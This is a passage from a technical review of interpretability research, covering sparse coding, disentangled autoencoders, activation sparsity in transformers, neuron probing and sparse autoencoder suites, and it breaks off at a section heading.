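Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Murphy and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of individual dimensions of word vectors. Precision was 46% when the vectors came from compressing word statistics to 300 dimensions with singular value decomposition, which finds the same kind of solution as a linear autoencoder with a narrow code. It was 92% with a sparse, non-negative code.

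### Edges, faces and cats

The first well-known codes with nameable units came from sparsity penalties. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a set of patterns whose weighted sums could rebuild small patches of natural photographs. They used 192 patterns and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten pictures of the American northwest, and minimised this cost:

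squared reconstruction error + λ × [S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …]

Here aᵢ is the weight of pattern i, λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. S is a function such as log(1 + x²), which gives a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few weights than when it is spread over many. After about 400,000 image presentations, most of the patterns looked like short edges or stripes, each with its own position, angle and scale. They resembled the stimuli that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity term, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch.

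Narrowness didn't produce the edges. The method also works with more patterns than the input has meaningful dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines this case further. However, some of the sparsity came from the method itself. The procedure for choosing the weights suppresses small values, so their distribution was peaked even with random patterns. Training made it more peaked, raising the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, from 7 to 20.

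Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tried a similar objective on a much larger scale. Their network had a billion trainable weights and three stages, each with a filtering layer, a layer that pools neighbouring filters and a layer that normalises contrast. Each stage had its own reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. They trained it on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Then they tested how well single neurons could pick out 13,026 faces among 37,000 images, using the best of 20 thresholds for each neuron. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces:

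| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Best neuron with random weights | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Plain deep autoencoder, three layers | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 82% | 77% | 75% |

The plain autoencoders barely beat a linear filter on bodies and did no better on faces or cats. This fits the rotation argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sparsity penalty, since the large network also had pooling and contrast normalisation. Removing the normalisation alone lowered its score on faces from 81.7% to 78.5%. Removing the frames with faces from the training set lowered it to 72.5%, so the face neuron depended on the training data.

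The table reports only the best neuron for each concept, which Le and colleagues picked using the same images they scored it on, so it doesn't show that a typical neuron was nameable. Faces made up 35% of the test images, but a face detector found them in under 3% of the patches sampled from the training data. At that lower rate, a much larger share of the neuron's detections would be false alarms.

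### What lines the units up

Higgins and colleagues took a different route, starting from the variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each input, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ for every code unit, and the decoder has to work from values drawn at random around those means. Training adds this penalty for each unit:

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The penalty is zero if μ is always 0 and σ is always 1, in which case the unit is pure noise and carries no information. Making the unit more precise increases the penalty. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1.

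One test of the β-VAE used 737,280 images, which showed a heart, an oval or a square in every combination of 1,024 positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Given a set of image pairs that all shared one factor, such as size, a linear classifier predicted that factor from the differences between the two codes in each pair, averaged over the set. It was right 99.2% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4, 61.6% for an ordinary VAE, 44.1% for an untrained VAE, and 84.9% for the top ten PCA components of the images.

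Both trained VAEs had codes of ten units, so the difference can't be due to width. In the β-VAE, one unit tracked horizontal position, one tracked vertical position, one tracked size, and two tracked rotation. These units are nameable but not sparse, since every shape has a position, a size and a rotation. Raising β too far made the code mix factors again.

This success is puzzling, because nothing in the idealised VAE objective favours one rotation of the code over another. Rolínek and colleagues trace it to a shortcut in the usual implementation, which adds noise to each unit independently. They give the example of a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three numbers:

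(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

If the noise in x has variance p and the noise in y has variance q, the noise adds an expected squared error of 50p + 3q, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. For a given penalty, the product pq is roughly fixed. If it is 1, the lowest possible error is about 24.5, which the network reaches by keeping x precise and letting y be noisy. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the error becomes 30.5p + 22.5q, which can't go below about 52.4. The minimum is higher because both units now have a large effect on the output, so the network can no longer let one be noisy without adding much error.

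If this explanation is right, allowing the noise in different units to be correlated should make all rotations equally good again. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on the same kind of shape images, using a disentanglement score from 0 to 1. The β-VAE scored 0.33, the version with correlated noise 0.12 and a plain autoencoder 0.09. Even 0.33 is low, yet the β-VAE scored almost perfectly on the other measure, so claims of disentanglement depend a good deal on the measure used.

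Independent noise separates directions by how strongly they affect the output, much as PCA does. Those directions may not be the factors a person would name. If two factors have equally strong effects, the noise does nothing to keep them apart.

Another way to break the tie is to forbid negative activations and penalize large ones. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues explain why this works in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022). Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that tracks e₁ alone needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going negative. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance but can fall to −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. The penalty depends on average squared activity, which is the baseline squared plus the variance, so it is larger for the mixed neuron.

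They prove that, for neurons that are linear functions of independent factors, each neuron represents at most one factor in the most efficient arrangement. In their experiments with small supervised networks, neurons mixed factors again when any one of the constraints was removed, and sparsity penalties did not have the same effect as the constraints. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) reports that networks trained to track what an object is and where it is represented the two in separate neurons only when trained with these constraints. Zhou and Klindt prove a similar result for classifiers with exactly as many neurons as variables.

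### The impossibility theorem

All these remedies assume something about the data or the network. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that learning without labels requires such assumptions. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors that generate the data. They show that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z.

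The simplest case is two independent factors that both follow a standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and follow the same curve. Rotation alone would change the distribution of factors spread evenly over an interval, but stretching each into a bell curve, rotating, and then reversing the stretching preserves it. In either case, the original factors z and the transformed factors f(z) can generate the same images equally often. A code with one unit per factor in z mixes all the factors in f(z), and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which set generated the images.

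Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, each with a code of ten units, covering six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some models did learn disentangled codes, but someone who didn't already know the factors had no dependable way to find them. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, didn't reliably identify the good models. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did only slightly better than random ones on another, matching or beating them 59% of the time.

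The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges. Locatello and colleagues suggest using weak supervision, such as knowing which images belong together or the order of frames in a video. Other researchers have proved that individual factors can be recovered if one can intervene on them, or if there are limits on how they combine to produce the data.

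*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) needs only a fairly weak assumption of this kind to resolve a remaining rotation. Suppose one factor affects three pixels and another affects three different ones, making six dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the two new variables affects all six pixels, making twelve. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies therefore recovers the original factors. The paper proves that this works in general, up to the order and sign of the factors, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels and the effects don't happen to cancel. The method requires a representation that is already correct except for a rotation, but no labels, decoder or reconstruction.

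Nelson and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different dictionaries, and they compare this to the difficulty the theorem describes.

### The layers on either side

If the bottleneck itself made features nameable, features in the layers just before and after it should be harder to name than those in the code. The main disentanglement studies can't test this because they score only the code. For example, the VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on shapes had ten code units between two encoder layers and three decoder layers of 1,200 units each, and they reported scores only for those ten. Le and colleagues compared layers at different depths and found better detectors in the higher ones, but every stage of their network had its own sparsity penalty.

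Whittington and colleagues examined every layer of networks with five hidden layers, though these were supervised networks, not autoencoders. With ReLUs and a penalty on activity and weights, every layer learned to represent the factors in separate neurons when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, early layers mixed them and only later layers separated them. Their explanation is that the energy argument applies only once a layer represents the factors linearly, which the early layers don't yet do. An encoder might show the same pattern, with mixed units near the pixels and better separated ones near the code, but this experiment doesn't test that.

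Image generators offer some evidence from networks that don't reconstruct their input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random vector into an image and is trained to make a second network classify that image as real. Elhage and colleagues cite earlier work that found interpretable neurons and directions in GANs. These examples show that nameable units can occur in GANs, but not how common they are or how they vary with depth. Measurements from 2026 cover sparse combinations of directions in diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

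A bottleneck is therefore not enough to produce nameable features, and one that is too narrow makes them harder to get. It may not be necessary either, because non-negative activations and a penalty on large weights can favour nameable units without a bottleneck, and many ordinary networks have both.

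## Single neurons, layer by layer

Ordinary transformers have no sparsity penalty on their neurons, but when the neurons use ReLU, training still leaves only a small share of them active on a typical token in every layer. This sparsity is weaker evidence of features than it may seem, because it also occurs in networks trained on pure noise, and a neuron that rarely fires can still respond to many unrelated things.

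### Firing rates in ReLU transformers

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a text model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, and counted how many of the 3,072 neurons in each layer's MLP had outputs above zero. Before training, about half did, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. After training, the average across all 24 layers was 2.7% (about 83 neurons), ranging from 1.1% (about 34) in the sparsest layer to 12.0% (about 369) in the densest. Both the encoder and the decoder became sparse, although no term in the training objective favors inactive neurons.

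Activations were also sparse in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. On average, 6.3% of its neurons fired. The model has a single encoder stack and no decoder, and it learns to label photographs rather than reconstruct them. Vision transformers normally use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives few exact zeros. Li and colleagues switched to ReLU to make active neurons easier to count, and accuracy barely changed, from 47.78% to 47.58%.

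In both models, the first few and last few layers fired more densely than the middle layers. Every layer's firing density was still far below the 50% of an untrained network, on both training and new data. Sparse firing therefore doesn't require a bottleneck or a penalty.

The set of active neurons changes from token to token, so the low average doesn't come from a few neurons that always fire while the rest never do. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5-Base and recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired. A few fired on about half the tokens, but around 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of them, and every neuron fired at least once. The other layers looked similar.

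Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower versions fell that low. Widening the MLPs lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number, so which of two layers with different widths is sparser can depend on whether you compare percentages or counts.

### Training on noise

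One rival explanation is that sparsity comes from the structure of the world. Li and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by removing structure from the vision transformer's training data. In one version they gave the photographs random labels, in another they replaced the photographs with random pixels, and in a third they did both and never repeated an image. The third version has no pattern to learn, and the network can't memorise the examples because each appears only once.

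| Training data | Early layers, compared with normal training | Later layers, compared with normal training | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all labels random | Sparser | Denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels | Sparser | Denser | Below 10% in every layer |
| Unlimited random pixels and random labels | Sparser | Middle layers much denser | Near 10–20% in the middle layers |

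In all three cases, far fewer neurons fired after training than before. So sparse firing doesn't require meaningful labels, natural images, or a training set small enough to memorise. But the data did affect how much each layer fired. Beyond the early layers, firing was sparser with real photographs and labels than with noise, so part of the sparsity there may reflect what the network has learned about the world.

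In a network trained on random pixels, most neurons are silent on any given input, even though the data contain no objects or textures to represent. A layer's low firing rate is therefore not evidence that it contains nameable features. A random-weights control would not have shown this, because neurons in an untrained ReLU network fire about 50% of the time, which makes any trained network look sparse by comparison. A network trained the same way on meaningless data is a more informative control.

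### Why training silences neurons

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training process itself, and they prove a result about its first step. Suppose the last layer of a network adds up the output directions v₁, v₂, … of its neurons, each weighted by the neuron's activation, to give an output f. The loss is half the squared distance between f and the target y. If neuron i is active at strength pᵢ, the loss changes with pᵢ at this rate:

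vᵢ · (f − y) = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (the sum of pⱼ vᵢ · vⱼ over the other active neurons) − vᵢ · y

At the start of training, the output directions are random and unrelated to each other or to the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is always positive. Lowering the activation of an active neuron therefore reduces the loss on average, whatever the data. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, which increases the error.

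The proof covers only the last layer and the first training step, because after that step the output directions depend on the labels. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation that covers deep networks throughout training. They built on *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which connects silent neurons to how ordinary training tends to settle in flat regions, where small weight changes hardly affect the loss.

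The connection is easiest to see for a network that processes one token at a time. Let x be the input to an MLP with ReLU neurons, and let gⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with the activation of neuron j. If the neuron is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is gⱼx. If it is silent, the gradient is zero. Adding up the squared lengths of these gradients gives the number of active neurons times the average of gⱼ² among them times ‖x‖², so:

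number of active neurons = total squared gradient / (‖x‖² × average gⱼ² of the active neurons)

Peng and colleagues prove that the numerator, averaged over the training data, equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves. A flatter loss therefore means fewer active neurons if the denominator stays the same. They extend the result to transformers by treating each token as if it had its own copy of the weights.

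In their vision transformers, however, the numerator rose during training, and firing became sparser because the denominator rose faster. The equation holds no matter what causes the sparsity, so it doesn't explain why the inputs and gradients grow as they do. Late in training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, firing became somewhat denser again.

In their most revealing experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the activation function with one whose flat part isn't at zero. ReLU outputs 0 for all negative inputs, whereas the new functions have a flat stretch where they output 1.6 or −1.6. Many neurons should end up on this stretch if training favours flatness, but few should if it favours inactive neurons. In most of the deeper layers, at least 70% of the neurons ended up there, even though this made most activations nonzero. The researchers also modified the MLPs in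 a way that strengthens the effect, so the 70% may not carry over to a standard network.

This suggests that training moves neurons to wherever their output stops responding to small changes, which with ReLU happens to be zero. It also affects how sparsity should be counted. A neuron that outputs 1.6 on most inputs and other values on a few is as selective as one that usually outputs 0, but it would be classed as always active if we counted nonzero activations.

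### Models without exact zeros

Most recent language models use gated designs such as SwiGLU instead of ReLU. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that natural sparsity is "largely absent" from such models, including Mistral, Gemma and Llama.

The activation function alone can make this difference. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.03 billion weights. Such a model replaces a wide MLP with many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Within each expert, some neurons used SwiGLU and the others used the square of a ReLU. Both kinds had the same inputs and training data. After training without any sparsity penalty, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU neurons' activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0% for the SwiGLU neurons.

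*Stochastic activations* (2025) similarly reports that a language model with 1.5 billion weights had no zero activations with SiLU, but about 80% were zero after fine-tuning with ReLU, which reduced its quality somewhat. It also found that the weights in many rows of the first weight matrix had shrunk to almost nothing. A neuron with such weights hardly responds to any input, so some of these zeros come from neurons that training has effectively switched off. Those zeros make the layer sparser without making any neuron more selective. In T5, by contrast, every neuron in the tested layer fired on some tokens.

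Even without exact zeros, some neurons matter more than others. Ge also trained a comparison model with only SwiGLU neurons, 576 per expert, and then kept only the largest activations for each token. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.97 with all 576 neurons. It rose barely, to 14.02, with the largest 288 and noticeably, to 14.55, with the largest 144.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured the same kind of tolerance, their critical sparsity, in open models from three companies:

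| Model | Neurons per MLP | Share that can be zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13,824 | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% |

Larger models can usually have more neurons set to zero, as with T5, but the Qwen models don't follow this trend strictly. Even Gemma 3 27B needs about a quarter of its neurons, or roughly 5,600 per layer, while T5-Base uses about 83. The two figures measure different things, and Szatkowski and colleagues regard their sparsity estimate as a lower bound, since a method tuned to each layer might remove more neurons. Still, these models appear to be less sparse than T5 even when their near-zero activations are counted as zero.

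The pattern across layers also varies between models. In the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B, a single setting of the top-p rule removed the most activations in the earliest and latest layers and slightly fewer in the middle, the reverse of T5. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, average sparsity was fairly even across layers, but some experts were much sparser than others in the same layer. There is no sign of a depth at which sparse firing generally begins or ends.

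Transformers don't need dense firing to perform well, even with smooth activation functions. Chong You and colleagues redesigned Google's Gemma 2 2B so that only about 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP are active on a given token, in all 26 layers, and it did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks. An explicit rule in their model sets the other neurons to zero, so the result doesn't show that ordinary transformers learn to fire this sparsely.

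### Labelled detectors in image networks

Even in a layer where few neurons fire, it remains to be seen whether what they respond to has a name. For image networks, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to count nameable units in *Network Dissection*. They used a collection of pictures in which people had marked the regions showing particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions for each concept, over the whole collection:

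overlap score = area covered by both / area covered by either

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. Because several units can detect the same concept, the main result for a layer is the number of different concepts its units detect.

This is a lenient standard. If a unit's active regions and the regions labelled "dog" each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042. The unit passes, although it misses 92% of the dog pixels and 92% of its active area lies outside them. A detector in this sense matches a concept much better than chance, but the concept can still be a poor predictor of when the unit fires.

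In AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, most detectors in the first two layers were for colours and textures, and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. The measure itself partly explains this difference. Units in early layers respond to only a small part of the image, so they can hardly cover a whole dog, and a unit that detects edges at a certain angle isn't counted if edges aren't among the labels. A low count in an early layer can therefore mean that its units detect nameable features that the labels don't include.

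Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the fifth layer's activation vectors and counted detectors along the new axes, to test whether any direction in the layer would work as well as the units. A rotation loses no information, but most of the detectors disappeared, so the neuron axes in this layer line up with nameable concepts better than random directions do. AlexNet, which is trained only to label images, acquired this alignment without a bottleneck. The result fits the view that ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis, though it doesn't show that every unit matches a nameable concept.

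### Probing for a few neurons

*Network Dissection* starts from a unit and looks for a matching concept. Probing goes the other way, starting with a labelled property, such as whether a text is in French, and training a simple classifier to predict it from a layer's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so its success shows only that the information is there somewhere. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. It predicts that the property is present if this sum is positive:

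w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

Here a₁ to aₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, and the weights w and offset b are learned. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron tracks the property, but if it takes k = 10, the information is spread over several neurons.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied such probes to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 properties, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property. They then trained a probe on these and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest probe weights. For small k, they also used an algorithm that can prove its choice is the best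 available.

They scored the probes on new data by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are. With a recall of 90% and a precision of 15%, for example, it is only about 0.26.

A probe that needs several neurons can be hard to interpret. Suppose no single neuron identifies living female footballers but three together do. The feature might be in superposition across three polysemantic neurons, or the neurons might each have a clear meaning: "alive", "female" and "footballer". Gurnee and colleagues did find single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. The probe's score is the same under either explanation, so researchers have to check what else makes each neuron fire.

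### Word pairs in the early layers

Language models often have to combine tokens to represent their meaning. For example, "social security" is two tokens, and it means something quite different from "social" and "security" in other contexts. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 such pairs, looking for neurons that fire on the pair but not when either word appears in a different pair. They found many neurons in the early layers that made this distinction almost perfectly.

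On a broader sample of text, these neurons also responded to many other things. One early neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated fragments. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have called it a detector for that sequence of letters.

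The layer can still represent "social security" reliably by using several of these neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to the phrase. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for almost anything else. They believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons observed in a real language model.

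They also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. In an idealised model of how neurons might store many word pairs at once, the neurons need large incoming weights and strongly negative offsets, which keep them inactive unless the right words occur together. In the Pythia models, the first quarter of the layers had this combination much more than later layers did. This evidence is indirect, since large weights and negative offsets could have other causes.

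### Context neurons in the middle layers

The middle layers had neurons that each seemed to represent a single kind of text, such as French, US patents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the billion-weight model fired on it only in Go. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that context is useful enough to justify a dedicated neuron. Context is also harder to store in superposition than word pairs are, since several kinds of context can apply to the same text.

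To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised its loss on French by 8% on average, while removing one from the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text barely changed in either model, so the neurons affect the prediction of French and don't merely correlate with it. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smallest, so it may have many others that carry similar information. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that the neuron lacks a clear meaning.

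Gurnee and colleagues say that it is "extremely difficult to prove" that a neuron has only one meaning. First, the meaning is hard to define. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, so "French" and "code" are only approximate labels. Second, a neuron might also respond to something that hardly ever appears in a sample. Ruling this out would take a search through billions of tokens.

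Another of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the other activations were on section headings. The test set had too few headings to lower the score much, so the high F1 was weak evidence of what the neuron usually responds to.

On average, larger models represented properties with fewer neurons. Some properties, such as certain facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while the representation of parts of speech changed little with size. For other properties, a larger model could replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for all words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis. A probe for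 capitals that used only one neuron would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model's neurons were more specific.

### Describing every neuron

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, credits Bills and colleagues (2023) with an influential alternative, which was to have GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. GPT-4 wrote each description from texts that strongly activated the neuron, then tried to use the description to predict the neuron's activity. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 on this test. Some of the failures may be due to the describing model or the reliance on strong activations, but most neurons didn't get an accurate short name this way.

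Two methods from 2026 describe a neuron in several parts rather than giving it a single name. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses one language model to describe the texts that activate a neuron and another to split that description into separate conditions, each of which can activate the neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) divides a neuron's weights into "channels", each associated with its own group of words. A language model describes each channel, then combines the descriptions into one for the whole neuron.

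Such descriptions may predict a neuron's activity better than a single phrase, but a list of conditions isn't a short name, so they don't make the neuron nameable. If each condition or channel has a clear meaning, this suggests that the nameable units are either smaller than neurons or directions across several neurons. Researchers use dictionaries fitted to the same layers to find such directions.

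### Sparse firing without single names

Sparse firing and polysemantic neurons can easily occur together. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons could recognise word pairs by activating a different set of three neurons for each pair. A later layer could then detect a given pair by adding up the activations of its three neurons. If each active neuron has the value 1, the right pair gives a sum of 3, and any other pair gives at most 2 because it shares at most two of those neurons.

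There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three neurons out of 1,000, so in principle the layer could tell that many pairs apart. Only 0.3% of the neurons would fire on any input, a smaller share than in any layer of T5-Base. But if the layer used every combination, each neuron would respond to 498,501 different pairs, and no short description could cover them.

Sparse firing also makes this arrangement work. If two pairs with no neurons in common were present at once, six neurons would fire. Those six contain 20 sets of three, so the later layer would detect 18 pairs that aren't there. Word pairs avoid this problem because only one pair can end at a given token. Contexts such as "French" and "legal text" often overlap, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that contexts seem to have dedicated neurons.

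The reverse combination is possible too, as with the β-VAE's units for position and size, which are nameable but not sparse.

Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhage and colleagues in which changing the activation function to encourage sparse firing increased the share of interpretable neurons. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that such changes remove superposition. They think it more likely that superposition is useful to language models, and that a design that appears to eliminate it either hides it elsewhere or makes the model worse.

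## Sparse combinations of directions, layer by layer

In both language models and image generators, a few dozen dictionary directions reconstruct most of the variance in nearly every layer tested. The first layers are usually the easiest to reconstruct. But what the reconstruction misses often affects the network more than its size suggests. Some of the differences between layers also come from the tool used to measure them.

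### A direct test on BERT

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested whether a language model's activation vectors are sparse sums of directions, and how this changes with depth. For each vector, they found the direction with the largest dot product, subtracted a multiple of it, moved to the next best direction, and stopped when no direction would get a positive strength. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, computes all the strengths in one step. They alternated this search with small improvements to the dictionary.

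Counting the directions with nonzero strength gave too high a number on artificial data, so they used what they call the normalized loss. For a single vector x with reconstruction x̂ and strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, it is:

normalized loss = [‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)] / (λ × the largest strength)

The numerator is the basic SAE's loss. Suppose three directions with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.5 rebuild a vector perfectly, and λ is 0.1. The loss is then 0.2, and dividing it by 0.1 gives 2 rather than 3, because the two weaker directions count as half each. A squared reconstruction error of 0.05 would raise the result to 2.5, so a reconstruction that uses few directions but is inaccurate doesn't get a low score.

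To check the measure, Deng and colleagues built 256-dimensional vectors by adding together random directions from a set of 1,024, plus some noise. They knew the average number of directions active at once, and the normalized loss followed this average closely up to about 20, then levelled off. The loss was also clearly lower for these sparse sums than for three kinds of data without such structure: Gaussian (bell-curve) vectors, vectors with random directions and a few extreme lengths, and vectors whose coordinates are randomly 1 or −1. With only 64 dimensions, the contrast was weaker, and vectors with 20 active directions were hard to tell from unstructured data.

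The researchers first applied the measure to token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first block. In BERT, GPT-2 and a family of tiny story-writing models, the normalized loss was much lower than for Gaussian data. Many of the directions also had an obvious meaning. For example, the three strongest directions in GPT-2's embedding of "season" corresponded to words for television and radio shows, times of the year, and lengths of time.

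Deng and colleagues then ran four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia and fitted each layer with a dictionary that explained at least 98% of the variance. BERT learns to fill in missing words and has no bottleneck. All layers were sparse by the normalized loss. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, fell with depth, and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers detect more features at once, while the last ones keep only those needed for the prediction.

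This is good evidence that the vectors are closer to sparse sums than structureless data would be, but the control is fairly weak. Their Gaussian data vary equally in every direction, and they plot this control only for the embeddings. If ten directions contain most of a layer's variance, those ten will rebuild its vectors well even if the layer stores no sparse features. Random data with the same variances and correlations as the layer would be a harder test. They also used one λ for all layers of a model because adjusting it took too much compute, so differences in activation size may have affected the comparison between layers.

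### Why neurons and directions give opposite profiles

In T5 and the vision transformer, the largest share of neurons fired in the first few and last few layers. In BERT, the sums of directions were sparsest in the first and last layers. These results need not conflict, because they concern different vectors. The firing rates are for the wide layer inside each MLP, after the ReLU, while Deng and colleagues decomposed the narrower vectors that one BERT block passes to the next.

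An early layer can easily be dense in active neurons but sparse in dictionary directions. The vector that enters the first block depends on little besides the current token and its position, so a few directions may account for nearly all of it. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each responding to a pattern in this vector, and a single token may activate hundreds of them. If the same few hundred neurons fire at the same strengths whenever the token is "season", a dictionary with one direction per token can reconstruct their activity from a single entry.

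Something similar could happen near the output, where a few directions might be enough to favour a handful of likely words, while the MLP uses many neurons to compute them. This is a guess, because neither group measured both quantities in the same layers. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the models rather than between neurons and directions, since T5-Base has 24 layers and the BERT models have at most eight.

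### Autoencoders for every layer

Training SAEs on every layer of a larger model takes far more compute. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. They fitted SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model, and also covered three layers of the 27B model. The project used over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3.

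Other groups have since released similar suites. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces a suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares it with the others:

| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per SAE |
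|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | Attention, MLP, residual stream (8B: residual stream only) | 16,000 or 65,000 |

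The suites let researchers compare how much a sparse code loses at each depth, but fitting an SAE to every layer doesn't show that every layer is sparse.

### How much the reconstruction loses

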